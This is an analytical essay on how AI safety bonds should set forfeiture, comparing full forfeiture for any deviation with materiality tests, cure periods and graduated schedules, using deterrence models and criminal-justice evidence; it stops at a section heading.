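# Materiality thresholds, cure periods and graduated forfeiture in AI safety bonds

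## What a safety bond is and what its forfeiture rule decides

A safety bond is money that an AI developer deposits, or gets a bank to guarantee, and loses in whole or part if it breaks a stated safety commitment. This loss, which is governed by the bond's terms, is called forfeiture. The idea comes from older industries. A building contractor gives the client a performance bond, which pays out if the contractor abandons the job, and a mining company gives the state a bond that pays for restoring the land if the company does not. An AI developer's bond would back promises to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, protect it from theft, and report the test results.

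Any such bond needs a rule for how much the developer forfeits. Suppose one developer publishes a promised test report three days late, while another releases a model that failed its safety tests. Both have broken a commitment, and making both forfeit the whole bond would be simple but harsh. Sparing the first developer requires a way to distinguish the two cases, and whoever applies the rule will be dealing with a company that could lose a lot of money depending on the decision.

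### The parts of a bond

The developer posts the money. It can pay cash into an escrow account held by an independent third party, or buy a guarantee from a bank, which pays on forfeiture and then recovers the sum from the developer. Either way, the developer has to bear the loss. If an insurer absorbed it permanently, the developer would have little at stake beyond its premium.

In mining, a strong reason to demand money in advance is that the company may be bankrupt when payment is due. That reason is weaker for major AI developers, because *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that they would be unable to pay the damages a court might award. For these developers, a bond mainly adds commitment. The developer accepts the penalty before it knows how much it would gain by breaking its promise, and it can lose the money for the breach itself, before anyone is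 harmed and without a lawsuit over causation. For small developers, the risk of bankruptcy may still be a strong reason to demand the money in advance.

Forfeited money could go to people the breach harmed, to the public treasury or to a fund for safety research, or it could be destroyed. *Resourced Authority* (2026) models how to govern AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. In its model, the company deploying an agent posts a bond, and part of the bond is destroyed ("burned") according to the harm that verifiers confirm. The developer loses the same amount wherever the money goes, so the choice has little effect on its incentives, but it has more effect on other parties' incentives. A regulator that keeps the money has a reason to find breaches, and a rival that stood to collect it would have a stronger one.

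For that reason the recipient should probably not also be the adjudicator, the person or body that decides whether a breach occurred and how much the developer forfeits. A court, an arbitrator, a regulator or a standing panel could fill the role. Any of them would depend on facts from inside the company, which outsiders have only recently begun to get. Amodei (2026), who leads the developer Anthropic, reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access close to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduces four organisations in a similar pilot (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce), with protocols for settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. Such assessors could supply an adjudicator with findings, but a bond would still need someone with the authority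 to keep the money.

A developer forfeits the money in a safety bond when it breaches a commitment that the bond names, whereas insurance is triggered by a loss. A developer could therefore forfeit money for skipping a promised test even if no accident followed, and could lose nothing from the bond after an accident if it had kept every promise.

### Safety frameworks: the commitments to be bonded

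The obvious source of commitments is a developer's safety framework, its published policy on which dangers it tests for, which safeguards it then applies and how it reports on both. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy. Eleven cover protecting model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, from theft. Nine set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which stronger protection becomes necessary. Nine give conditions for halting a release, eight for halting development, and seven commit to testing in a way that does not underestimate the model's abilities.

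Many of these promises are conditional. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls them if-then commitments. In its example, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer will add enhanced security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. Such conditions are sometimes met. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its framework, and that it therefore required stronger safeguards. A developer can breach a bonded if-then commitment by failing to apply the safeguard, or by failing to notice or admit that the model has crossed the threshold.

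Other statements in the frameworks are closer to plans. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set in February 2026 and due by January 2027, to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that would match all the participants in its public bounty programme. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, and finished early, in October. If it had finished late, a bond that treated the goal as a promise would have punished the company for trying something hard.

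The frameworks also change. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to them, notes that a commitment on deleting model weights disappeared from Anthropic's framework. The company's accompanying post announced the removal of hard unilateral commitments as a class but did not mention that one. The study also quotes a promise to pause training until a particular security standard was in place, and a promise to delay development "as needed", which lapses if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. An adjudicator could check the pause against a record of dates, but the delay depends on what the company believes about its rivals. A bond therefore has to specify the version and date of the text it covers, and what happens when the developer rewrites that text, because otherwise the developer could avoid forfeiture by deleting a commitment before breaking it.

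### Has anyone posted one?

No AI developer was publicly known to have posted a safety bond by early December 2026, and no deposit has been announced for the newest commitments. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. Duball reported it under the headline *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December the companies added deadlines. Each is to form a team to monitor model safety and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by the end of January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), and they set no deadline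 for the auditors to finish.

Some commitments have the force of law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and ARI (2026) counts three US states with statutes on such frameworks. A statutory fine differs from a bond because the developer sets nothing aside beforehand, and the legislature, not the developer, chooses the amount and usually caps it.

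The closest proposals in finance are modelled on catastrophe bonds, which insurers use to pass hurricane and earthquake risk to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) applies this model to AI. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, and the developer pays them a yearly fee. If a defined catastrophe occurs, "some or all" of the money goes to pay for the damage, but the article does not specify what determines how much. The trigger might be a court decision, a measurable event, or total losses across the industry. In one suggested two-stage design, a technical failure moves the funds into escrow and a court's finding of liability then releases them. The article estimates that five developers paying about $10 million a year each could support a pool of $350 million to $500 million.

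The AI risk bond, a closely related design from 2026, is more explicit about what triggers a loss. Its typical trigger is a documented departure by an AI system from stated objectives or safety policies that leads to harmful or materially misleading results, so investors lose nothing if a departure has no such results. Each developer writes its own trigger before the sale, and investors demand a higher return if they find the wording weak. The design does not settle whether partial loss is possible. Its verbal description allows investors to lose some or all of their money, but in its mathematical model they lose everything if the system's impact falls below a set threshold and are otherwise repaid with a return.

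Neither scheme is a safety bond in the sense used here, because the investors bear the loss when the trigger is met. At the yearly fee of 10 to 14 per cent that AI Frontiers suggests, a developer would pay $100 million to $140 million a year for a $1 billion pool. It would pay the same amount whether or not it kept its promises, unless a safety rating changed the fee. The developer's incentive to keep them therefore depends on how well investors can judge its conduct in advance.

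*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes an arrangement in which a state that breaks its promise loses its own property. They ask how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One of their more speculative answers is escrow, in which the government hands funds, other assets or computing hardware to a third party and gets them back only if it honours the commitment. The hardware could be kept in a foreign jurisdiction while Americans went on using it remotely, and the host could seize or destroy it after a violation. Patell and Guest consider when the assets should be returned, how large they should be, and whether a country that had broken its commitment might take them back by force, but they set no scale of partial loss. They hardly need one for a breach as extreme as an attack on another state's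 existence, but a safety framework contains dozens of promises that vary widely in importance.

Proposals for AI agents come closer to graduated forfeiture. *Resourced Authority* proposes harm-based burning, and *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that an agent that violates its constraints should lose the payment held in escrow plus a penalty proportional to the violation's severity. The second paper leaves the detailed design to later work.

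### When forfeiture deters

Let B be the size of the bond, f the share of it that the rule takes for a given breach, and p the chance that someone finds the breach and the adjudicator punishes it. Let G be what the developer gains by breaking the commitment on purpose, for instance the revenue from releasing a model a month early. A developer that breaches gains G for certain and loses f × B with probability p. On average it comes out ahead by G − p × f × B. A developer that keeps its word gains and loses nothing, so the bond deters the breach when

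p × f × B > G.

Suppose a developer posts a bond of $1,000 million, and a deliberate breach has an even chance of being found and punished (p = 0.5). If the penalty is the whole bond (f = 1), it would deter any breach worth less than $500 million to the developer. Forfeiting a smaller share would lower that threshold proportionally.

| Share forfeited (f) | Loss if punished | Deters gains below |
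|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000 million | $500 million |
| 50% | $500 million | $250 million |
| 10% | $100 million | $50 million |
| 1% | $10 million | $5 million |

The condition also gives the share of the bond that must be forfeited to deter a breach of a given value. Deterring a breach worth $200 million requires forfeiting more than 40 per cent of the bond. Even full forfeiture would not deter a breach worth $600 million, which would take a bond of more than $1,200 million or a chance of punishment above 0.6. A lenient forfeiture rule weakens deterrence as much as poor detection does. Halving either the share forfeited (f) or the chance of punishment (p) lowers the ceiling on the gain the bond can deter from $500 million to $250 million.

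The formula simplifies by assuming that the developer weighs average outcomes in money, ignores its reputation and keeps G even if caught. If punishment also took away the gain, the developer would keep G only with probability 1 − p, and the same bond would deter gains of up to $1,000 million. Taking away the gain may be possible when it is revenue, but is much harder when it is a lead over rivals.

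G will also change over time. Patell and Guest point out that a sum that looks very large today could be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made far richer, and suggest that the amount in escrow might rise over time. Similarly, a bond that stays at $1,000 million matters less to a developer whose revenue doubles.

Two further limits affect the choice of rule. First, the condition covers only deliberate breaches. An accidental breach brings no gain for the penalty to outweigh, so the threat of forfeiture can only encourage more care, and forfeiture will sometimes take money from a company that was already careful. Second, the formula treats p as fixed while f varies, but p may fall as f rises, because an adjudicator who thinks a penalty excessive may decline to impose it.

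### Four rules and how they combine

The forfeiture rule sets f, the share of the bond that is forfeited. Under the any-deviation rule, f is 1 for every departure from a bonded commitment, however small. A materiality test sets f to zero for deviations that are not serious enough. The rest are called material breaches, and f stays at 1 for them if the bond has no other rule. A cure period is a fixed time after notice of a breach during which repairing the breach lowers f, possibly to zero. A graduated schedule is a table or formula that fixes f in advance for each kind of breach.

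It is tempting to treat these as rivals, and the any-deviation rule does exclude the others. The remaining three are compatible because they settle different matters: whether a deviation counts, whether the developer can still repair it, and how much it loses. One way to write the combination is

f = m × s × (1 − c),

where m is 1 for a material breach and 0 otherwise, s is the share in the schedule, and c is the part of the forfeiture that timely repair removes. The any-deviation rule is the special case in which m and s are always 1 and c is always 0.

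A $1 billion bond with a materiality threshold, a cure period and graduated forfeiture might work as follows. A developer that publishes a report three days late has not committed a material breach, so m = 0 and it forfeits nothing. A developer that omits one promised test has committed a material breach, for which the schedule takes 20 per cent, or $200 million. If it runs the test within the cure period, this bond halves the loss to $100 million. A developer that knowingly releases a dangerous model without the promised safeguards has no right to cure and forfeits the full $1 billion. These percentages are invented, but the structure would work with others.

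The parts can overlap. A schedule that forfeits nothing for the least serious violations already contains a materiality test, and the seriousness of a violation can also determine whether a company may use a cure period. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes protections with this kind of limit, modelled on existing legal regimes. A company that discovers a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it can receive a reduced penalty or immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. A bond based on this model would have two thresholds of seriousness, a lower one below which nothing is forfeited and an upper one above which correcting the violation no longer reduces the forfeiture.

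Each added part also gives the adjudicator another decision to make, which the developer can contest. Under the any-deviation rule, the parties can dispute only whether the developer departed from the text.

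## The case for forfeiting the whole bond for any deviation

A defender of the any-deviation rule can admit that it is harsh but argue that it protects the public best, because developers under it will break the fewest promises.

### The argument for the rule

The economic part of the argument goes back to Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats an offender as someone who compares the expected return from an offence with the return from other uses of the same time. Raising either the chance of conviction or the punishment makes the offence less attractive. If deterrence were the only aim, Becker writes, society could reduce offences "almost at will" by bringing the chance of conviction close to 1 and setting punishments above the gain. In his model, society stops short of this because police and courts are expensive and prison hurts the taxpayer as well as the prisoner. Fines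 are an exception because someone else receives what the offender loses, so Becker puts their social cost at about zero, apart from the expense of collecting them.

A forfeited bond is like a fine that the authorities collected in advance. Taking the whole bond is no more trouble than taking a tenth of it, and it deters breaches worth ten times as much to the developer.

The rule also gives the parties less to argue about. Under a softer rule, lawyers could spend months disputing whether a delay was serious. Developers might value the clarity too. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, find it unsurprising that large, well-advised corporations will accept less favourable rules so long as the rules are clear. A vaguer standard makes it more likely that a regulator will disapprove of what a firm has done, and also that the firm has done far more than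 the law required, which gains it nothing.

Finally, the rule stops a developer from gradually weakening a promise. Suppose a developer has promised eight weeks of testing before each release. If it can fall two days short without forfeiting any money, it may do so with the next model, and after a few releases its staff may regard the shorter period as normal and start shortening that too. Under the any-deviation rule, the developer would forfeit the whole bond for cutting testing by even one day.

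The case for full forfeiture depends on four premises: every breach is deliberate, the adjudicator finds a breach only where one occurred, the adjudicator then takes the whole bond however excessive the penalty seems, and a developer that has broken one commitment cannot go on to commit a worse breach.

### Innocent slips

Large organisations break some promises by accident. A contractor delivers late, an engineer runs an outdated version of a test, or a report goes out without its appendix. Suppose that an assessor checks 40 commitments in a year, that each has a 2 per cent chance of an innocent slip, and that every slip comes to light because nobody tries to hide it. The chance of at least one is

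1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 0.55.

A developer that intends to keep its word will therefore lose the bond in more than half of years, at an average cost of about $554 million a year.

This also changes the calculation for a developer that is thinking of breaking a promise on purpose. In a year when it would have lost the bond through a slip, the deliberate breach costs it nothing extra. The breach makes a difference only in the other 44.6 per cent of years, and in half of those the developer gets away with it. So the breach adds

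0.446 × 0.5 ≈ 0.223

to the chance of forfeiture, which rises from 55 to 78 per cent. Multiplied by the $1,000 million bond, those 22 percentage points deter gains of up to about $223 million. Without the slips the same bond would deter gains of up to $500 million.

The damage grows with the number of promises the bond covers:

| Commitments checked | Chance of losing the bond by accident | Chance added by a deliberate breach | Deters gains below |
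|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 45 points | $452 million |
| 10 | 18% | 41 points | $409 million |
| 20 | 33% | 33 points | $334 million |
| 40 | 55% | 22 points | $223 million |
| 80 | 80% | 10 points | $99 million |

A developer that bonds more of its safety framework thus ends up with a weaker incentive to keep any one promise in it.

These figures assume that slips are independent. If slips cluster, because one careless team or one chaotic month causes several together, more years will pass without one and the bond will deter more. The figures also assume that assessors notice every slip. If they noticed only half, the chance of accidental forfeiture would be 33 per cent and the bond would deter gains of up to $334 million.

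The most important assumption is that the developer can lose the bond only once a year. If it had to replace the money immediately and could lose it again, a deliberate breach would add the full 50 points and deterrence would return to $500 million. But the 40 commitments produce 0.8 slips a year on average, so an honest developer would expect to pay $800 million a year for its accidents. If the bond can be lost only once a year, and the adjudicator takes it after an assessor reports a slip in March, the developer has nothing at stake until it posts the next one.

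Mistaken findings of breach do the same kind of harm. Suppose the adjudicator also has a 1 per cent chance, for each commitment, of finding a breach where none occurred, perhaps because a log is incomplete. The chance that an honest developer loses its bond then rises to 70 per cent, and the largest gain the bond can deter falls to about $149 million.

Economists who study courts reached this result some time ago. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, set out a theorem that Png published in 1986. Let a be the chance that someone who obeys the law suffers the penalty anyway, and e the chance that an offender escapes it. In the notation of the bond, the penalty deters a breach when

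B × (1 − a − e) > G.

The two chances enter the calculation in the same way, so punishing one more innocent person weakens deterrence as much as acquitting one more guilty person. In the example, a is 0.554 and e is 0.223, which gives the same limit of $223 million. Punishing an innocent slip is not strictly a judicial error, since the developer did depart from the text. But the effect on the developer's incentives is the same, because it can still lose the money after deciding to comply.

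Rizzolli and Stanca also tested the idea in the laboratory, where participants chose whether to steal from other participants under different probabilities of error. Both kinds of error significantly affected deterrence, and wrongful punishment had the larger effect. That difference disappeared when the experimenters held the expected utility gain from stealing constant, so ordinary risk aversion seems to explain it. Png's theorem assumes indifference to risk, which may fairly describe a company that could easily survive losing $1,000 million. A start-up that the loss would bankrupt is likely to be risk-averse, so accidental forfeiture would weaken deterrence for it more than the formula implies.

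Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, challenges the theorem that wrongful convictions weaken deterrence. Rizzolli and Stanca trace his objection to mistakes of identity, in which the court convicts the wrong person for a real crime. A burglar runs the same risk as an honest neighbour of being convicted of someone else's burglary, so that risk gives neither of them a reason to break the law. The objection holds when the punishments for the wrongful conviction and the actual crime add up, as two prison sentences can. It fails for a bond that the developer can lose only once, because an accidental forfeiture leaves nothing to forfeit for a deliberate breach.

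Accidents can also make a developer too careful about small things. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, model a defendant who does not know exactly what standard a court will apply. The defendant is tempted to comply too little because it might escape liability. But each extra precaution lowers the chance of having to pay at all, so the defendant may comply more than the harm justifies. The second effect is strongest when the penalty for a slight violation is large, and under the any-deviation rule that penalty is the entire bond.

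The version of their model closest to forfeiting the whole bond has a fixed fine, the same for every violation. Under that fine, the defendant values a precaution only for how much it lowers the chance of paying, regardless of how much harm it prevents. Suppose the developer could halve its rate of slips from 2 to 1 per cent. Its chance of accidental forfeiture would fall from 55 to 33 per cent, saving it an average of about $223 million a year. That happens to match the average cost to the developer of a deliberate breach, so it has as much financial reason to halve its clerical errors as to refrain from releasing a dangerous model on purpose.

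Some of the extra care would be useful, since a missing log can hide a real failure. But the money and staff would go where slips were most frequent, which may not be where the danger is greatest.

### When a worse breach remains

Someone who breaks a rule can often choose how badly to break it. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, an essay first published in 1970, built on Becker's theory and used this choice to explain why penalties should stop short of the maximum. Stigler observed that a thief who loses a hand for taking five dollars may as well take $5,000. Such a punishment provides no marginal deterrence, which is the extra penalty for a worse breach that gives someone who has already committed a small one a reason to stop there. Stigler's condition for rational enforcement is that expected penalties rise with expected gains, so that a larger offence never brings a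 larger net profit.

Forfeiting the whole bond for any deviation violates that condition. Suppose the developer with 40 bonded commitments would gain $230 million by skipping one slow test and $300 million by skipping all the tests. If it is equally likely to be caught either way, it expects to lose $223 million in both cases, so it expects to net $7 million from skipping one test and $77 million from skipping them all.

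A defender of full forfeiture can reply, however, that larger breaches may be more likely to be caught. Stigler expected the state to pursue larger crimes more tenaciously, and assessors would probably notice a missing test programme sooner than a missing test. If the chance of punishment for skipping everything were 0.8, the expected loss would rise to $357 million and the developer would skip only one test. Penalties outside the bond, such as statutory fines, lawsuits and lost customers, may also grow with the seriousness of the breach. But neither better detection nor outside penalties make the bond itself useful after a small breach has forfeited it, because the developer knows it has no deposit left to lose for the rest of the year.

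The best-known attempt to measure the effect concerns California's 1994 three-strikes law. A person with two earlier convictions for serious or violent felonies faced at least 25 years to life for any further felony, even a minor one, so robbing someone by force carried much the same sentence as stealing without force. Iyengar (2008), in *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, predicted that the law would reduce crime but make a larger share of the remaining crimes violent.

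To separate the law's effect from differences between offenders, Iyengar compared people who had committed the same crimes in different orders. On her reading of the law, a burglary counted as a first strike and any later felony added another. Someone convicted of burglary and then theft would therefore have two strikes, but someone convicted of the same crimes in the reverse order would have one. She measured how much the difference between such groups changed after the law took effect, and attributed that change to the harsher sentence. The data covered 17,264 people arrested in Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego between 1990 and 1999.

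Among people facing a third strike, the estimated chance of reoffending within two years fell by 28 per cent. Those who did reoffend were about 9 percentage points more likely to commit a violent crime and 8.5 points more likely to offend in another state, most often Nevada or Arizona. Iyengar estimated that the law prevented 148,000 non-violent and 74,000 violent crimes a year by discouraging people from offending, and caused 21,000 additional violent crimes by removing the extra penalty for violence. A defender of the any-deviation rule could fairly point out that, on these figures, the harsh penalty reduced violent crime in California overall.

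Iyengar also considered that violent offenders may be harder to deter, in which case the law removed mainly non-violent crimes and left violent ones as a larger share of the rest. She found no systematic way to separate the two explanations, though some details suggested that offenders had switched to more violent crimes. For instance, more of the rapes in the later period came with additional charges of burglary or theft, which would be consistent with burglars becoming more willing to commit a worse crime during a burglary.

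Open Philanthropy's *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, a review of studies on prison and crime, raises a more basic objection, arguing that Iyengar misread the statute. Only serious or violent felonies count as strikes, so a burglar who later commits a theft still has one strike, as does a thief who later commits a burglary. Her comparison groups therefore faced the same sentences, and differences between them cannot show the effect of a harsher sentence. The review quotes the statute's definition of a prior felony conviction, which seems to settle the point. The study is therefore weak evidence for either the drop in reoffending or the shift to violence.

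The same review offers little support for maximum penalties. Open Philanthropy re-examined a study by Helland and Tabarrok, in which people facing sentences about four times as long had roughly 15 per cent fewer arrests a year, and found that the effect was largely confined to drug crimes. Overall, it found little convincing evidence that longer or more frequent prison sentences deter crime at the levels now usual in the United States.

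Prison research would be an imperfect guide to bonds in any case. Raising a sentence from five years to twenty may mean little to someone who does not expect to be caught, whereas a company's finance department will notice the difference between losing $100 million and $1 billion. But a company that calculates this way should also be quicker than an individual offender to see that, once it has forfeited the whole bond, a second breach would not increase the forfeiture. The case for marginal deterrence in bonds therefore rests mainly on Stigler's logic, which fits such a company well.

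### Concealment and looser promises

Developers will discover many breaches before anyone else does. Suppose an internal review finds that a team skipped a promised test. If the developer reports this, it loses $1,000 million for certain. If it stays silent and outsiders have an even chance of finding out, it loses $500 million on average. Hiding the breach may also break a promise to report honestly, but the rule adds no further penalty for that, since the whole bond is already at stake. The developer might also hold fewer internal reviews, which matters for whether a bond should reward self-reporting.

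The rule also affects what developers promise, because they write their own safety frameworks. Stigler noted that some behaviour, such as being creative or steadfast in a crisis, is so hard to enforce that people either leave it out of contracts or enforce the promise only after a flagrant violation. A developer facing total forfeiture would have strong reason to omit commitments or word them so loosely that only a flagrant violation would count. "Within 30 days" could become "in a timely manner", and a list of named tests could become "appropriate evaluations". Ambitious targets, like Anthropic's target for finding ways around its own safeguards, would probably disappear.

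Vague wording would bring back the disputes that the rule was supposed to prevent. If a bond requires a "timely" report, an adjudicator has to judge what counts as timely, whereas a fixed deadline only requires checking dates.

A developer could also refuse to post a bond. Rizzolli and Stanca cite work by Kaplow and Shavell showing that judicial errors discourage people from taking part in socially useful activities. An expected loss of $554 million a year would strongly discourage an honest developer from posting a bond, particularly while bonds are voluntary.

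### What a defender can reply

One reply is to bond fewer promises and word them more precisely, which works well against accidental forfeiture. With five commitments instead of 40, the bond deters gains of up to $452 million. If clearer wording also cut the chance of a slip from 2 to 0.5 per cent, that maximum would rise to $488 million and an honest developer would lose its bond about once in 40 years. Clear yes-or-no promises also suit a fixed penalty better. Calfee and Craswell found that the traditional formula for a fine, the harm divided by the chance of punishment, is correct for a fixed fine only when the defendant has two options.

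The drawback is that no money backs the other 35 promises. The parties may also choose the five that are easiest to check instead of the five that matter most. If they choose well, so that breaching any bonded promise would be grave, much of the problem of marginal deterrence goes away too. But the parties have then already sorted serious breaches from trivial ones while drafting the bond, instead of leaving that to an adjudicator, and the any-deviation rule applies only to the promises they selected.

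Another reply is that developers can build a margin for error into their commitments. A developer that expects to finish a report in 25 days can promise it in 40, and one that plans to run 200 tests can promise 190. The threshold for a breach is still clear, but it is further from normal practice. If such margins reduced the chance of accidentally breaching each commitment to 0.2 per cent a year, a bond covering all 40 commitments would deter breaches worth up to $462 million to the developer, and the chance of losing the bond by accident would be 8 per cent a year.

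Developers would use up some of the margin. In Calfee and Craswell's model, an overcautious defendant responds to a looser standard by relaxing, but by less than the standard moved, so part of the margin remains. A margin suits promises about dates and quantities. It is much harder to apply to a promise not to release a model that has failed a safety test, because it would permit some of those releases. And a developer that misses even a generous deadline by one day still loses the whole bond, and then has no financial reason to avoid a worse breach.

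The last reply is to make the bond smaller. A bond of $100 million would cut the honest developer's expected loss from $554 million to $55 million a year, which might persuade more companies to take part. But it would also cut the largest gain the bond can deter by the same proportion, from $223 million to $22 million. Accidents would still remove more than half of the bond's deterrent effect, and a second breach would still cost the developer nothing once the bond was forfeited.

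A small penalty works better if the developer pays it for every breach. Open Philanthropy describes a Hawaiian probation programme that followed this principle. Judges warned participants that each violation, such as a failed or missed drug test, would lead to an immediate but brief stay in jail. In a randomised trial with 493 people, those assigned to the programme had, after a year, missed fewer appointments, failed fewer drug tests and spent less time in jail than those on ordinary probation. The judges tolerated no deviation, but each sanction was small enough to impose every time, and they could still punish the next violation. The result comes from one state and mostly concerns drug use, so it may not apply to companies.

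A bond could copy the design by taking, say, $10 million for every deviation and requiring the developer to top up the deposit. Accidents would cost an honest developer about $8 million a year. The charge would encourage punctual reports and complete records, but if a deliberate breach had an even chance of being punished, the charge would deter only breaches worth less than $5 million to the developer. Deterring a breach worth $200 million would require a charge of more than $400 million. If that charge applied to every deviation, an honest developer would pay over $320 million a year for accidents.

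## When a penalty is too harsh to be imposed

An adjudicator who must either take $1,000 million from a developer for a late report or take nothing may prefer to take nothing. This would be nullification, which occurs when the people who must find the breach or enforce the penalty fail to impose a penalty the rules require because they think it too harsh. Deterrence requires p × f × B > G. Raising f, the share forfeited, does not strengthen deterrence if p, the chance of punishment, falls in the same proportion, and it weakens deterrence if p falls further.

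### Who can stop a forfeiture

The adjudicator can decline to find a breach, perhaps by reading a deadline generously or requiring stronger proof than usual. The party entitled to the forfeited money can accept that a breach occurred and waive the payment. A court can strike down the forfeiture clause, and if the clause is in legislation, everyone subject to the clause then escapes the penalty. A developer that judges itself, for instance by deciding whether its own model has crossed a danger threshold, can avoid making the finding that would cost it money.

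Outsiders can count waivers and court rulings if the parties publish them. Breaches that nobody found are much harder to count, because a developer that avoided a finding looks the same to outsiders as one that kept its promise.

### Why a larger penalty can deter less

Becker's model lets the authorities choose the chance of punishment and its size separately. In models of this kind, it may be best to check rarely and impose the maximum penalty for every infraction. Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, argues that the chance of punishment depends on its size wherever a court must be convinced beyond reasonable doubt. As the penalty rises, the probability of conviction falls, so maximum penalties for every infraction may encourage crime. Andreoni concludes that fines should rise with the severity of the infraction.

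A simplified example shows how the link might work for a bond. Suppose an adjudicator thinks that letting a guilty developer go is as bad as wrongly taking $100 million from an innocent one. Let q be the probability, on the evidence, that the developer committed the breach, and let F be the sum at stake. Punishing carries an average cost of (1 − q) × F in wrongful forfeitures, and letting the developer go carries an average cost of q × $100 million. The adjudicator will therefore punish only if

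q > F / (F + $100 million).

The required certainty rises quickly with the penalty. The last column of the table shows the average loss for a guilty developer who comes before the adjudicator, assuming q is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

| Forfeiture | Certainty required | Average loss if guilty |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 50% | $50 million |
| $150 million | 60% | $60 million |
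| $500 million | 83% | $83 million |
| $1,000 million | 91% | $91 million |

On these figures, forfeiting the whole bond still deters most, but it takes nearly seven times as much money as forfeiting $150 million and deters only about one and a half times as well. This ranking depends on how often the evidence is very strong. If the evidence reached 91 per cent certainty in only one breach in twenty, the average loss under full forfeiture would be $50 million, and the $150 million penalty would deter more.

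Andreoni's argument concerns the criminal standard of proof. An arbitrator in a contract dispute would normally ask only whether a breach was more likely than not. An arbitrator who would have to order the forfeiture of $1,000 million may want to be surer than that, but the effect should be weaker where the formal standard is lower.

Decision-makers can also be reluctant to impose a harsh penalty after a breach has been proved. Suppose a developer has posted a bond of $1,000 million and everyone agrees that it has committed a minor breach, for which the rules demand the whole bond. If the adjudicator, the beneficiary or a court refuses to impose the penalty in nine cases out of ten, the developer loses $100 million on average. If the rules demanded only 15 per cent of the bond and the authorities imposed it 90 per cent of the time, the developer would lose $135 million on average. With an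 even chance that anyone finds and proves the breach in the first place, full forfeiture would deter breaches worth up to $50 million to the developer, and the milder rule would deter those worth up to $67.5 million.

These percentages are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. Full forfeiture would deter more than the milder rule if the authorities imposed it in over 13.5 per cent of proven cases. A lower rate is plausible for a report three days late but implausible for the knowing release of a dangerous model, so nullification is mainly a problem for small breaches.

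Even if penalties should be milder for small breaches, they need not rise in proportion to harm. *How Optimal Penalties Change with the Amount of Harm* (Rasmusen, 1995) shows that when false convictions are damaging and careful trials are expensive, the best penalty sometimes jumps at a certain level of harm instead of rising smoothly.

### Juries at the Old Bailey

The best evidence that fact-finders respond to the size of a penalty comes from *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts* (Bindler and Hjalmarsson, 2018), which studies trials at London's central criminal court from 1772 to 1871. Punishments became much milder twice during that period, for reasons unrelated to any particular defendant.

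Parliament abolished the death penalty for shoplifting in 1820, for animal theft in 1832, for burglary and robbery in 1837, and for rape in 1841. Murder remained capital throughout, and manslaughter had never been capital. Bindler and Hjalmarsson could therefore compare the change in verdicts for an offence that had just stopped being capital with the change over the same years for offences whose punishment had stayed the same. This comparison removes the effect of any general trend in how strict juries were.

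Bindler and Hjalmarsson's main estimates cover about 104,700 cases between 1803 and 1871. After abolition, juries were 16 to 17 percentage points more likely to convict defendants of the offence charged. Among defendants they convicted, verdicts on a lesser offence fell by 15 points and recommendations for mercy by 6. Convictions on any charge rose by 7.6 to 9.2 points, but this figure is less secure because, under the strictest statistical test, a result that large would turn up about one time in ten even if abolition had no effect. The American Economic Association's *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (2018) puts this rise at 22 points, more than twice what the detailed tables support.

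The other change came in 1776, when the American Revolution stopped Britain from shipping convicts to its American colonies. Transportation, which had made up about 75 per cent of sentences, fell to zero, and prison largely replaced it. Convictions rose by about 5 points, according to the American Economic Association. This figure only compares convictions before and after, so other changes in wartime London could have contributed to the rise.

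Abolition could have changed which cases came to trial, and so made juries look harsher than they had become. For example, victims who had been unwilling to see a thief hang might have started to prosecute. Bindler and Hjalmarsson found no consistent change in the number of cases after abolition, which makes this less likely, although the mix of cases could have shifted while the total stayed level.

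For a bond, the size of the effect matters as much as whether there is one. Juries convicted about 72 per cent of defendants of some offence, so a change of 9 points is roughly an eighth of the conviction rate. In the invented example, the authorities' willingness to impose the penalty fell by 80 points, from 90 to 10 per cent. The Old Bailey data confirm that people soften their verdicts when the penalty appals them, but they don't show that harsh penalties deter less overall. With a 9-point change, a punishment only slightly more frightening than its replacement could have made up for the lost convictions.

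The verdicts suggest that a bond might fare worse. Juries often showed leniency by convicting defendants of a less serious crime, such as theft instead of burglary. Under the any-deviation rule, an adjudicator who would prefer to take a tenth of the bond must either take all of it or find for the developer, so some cases that would have ended in a lesser verdict will presumably end in no penalty.

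### Lenders that waive

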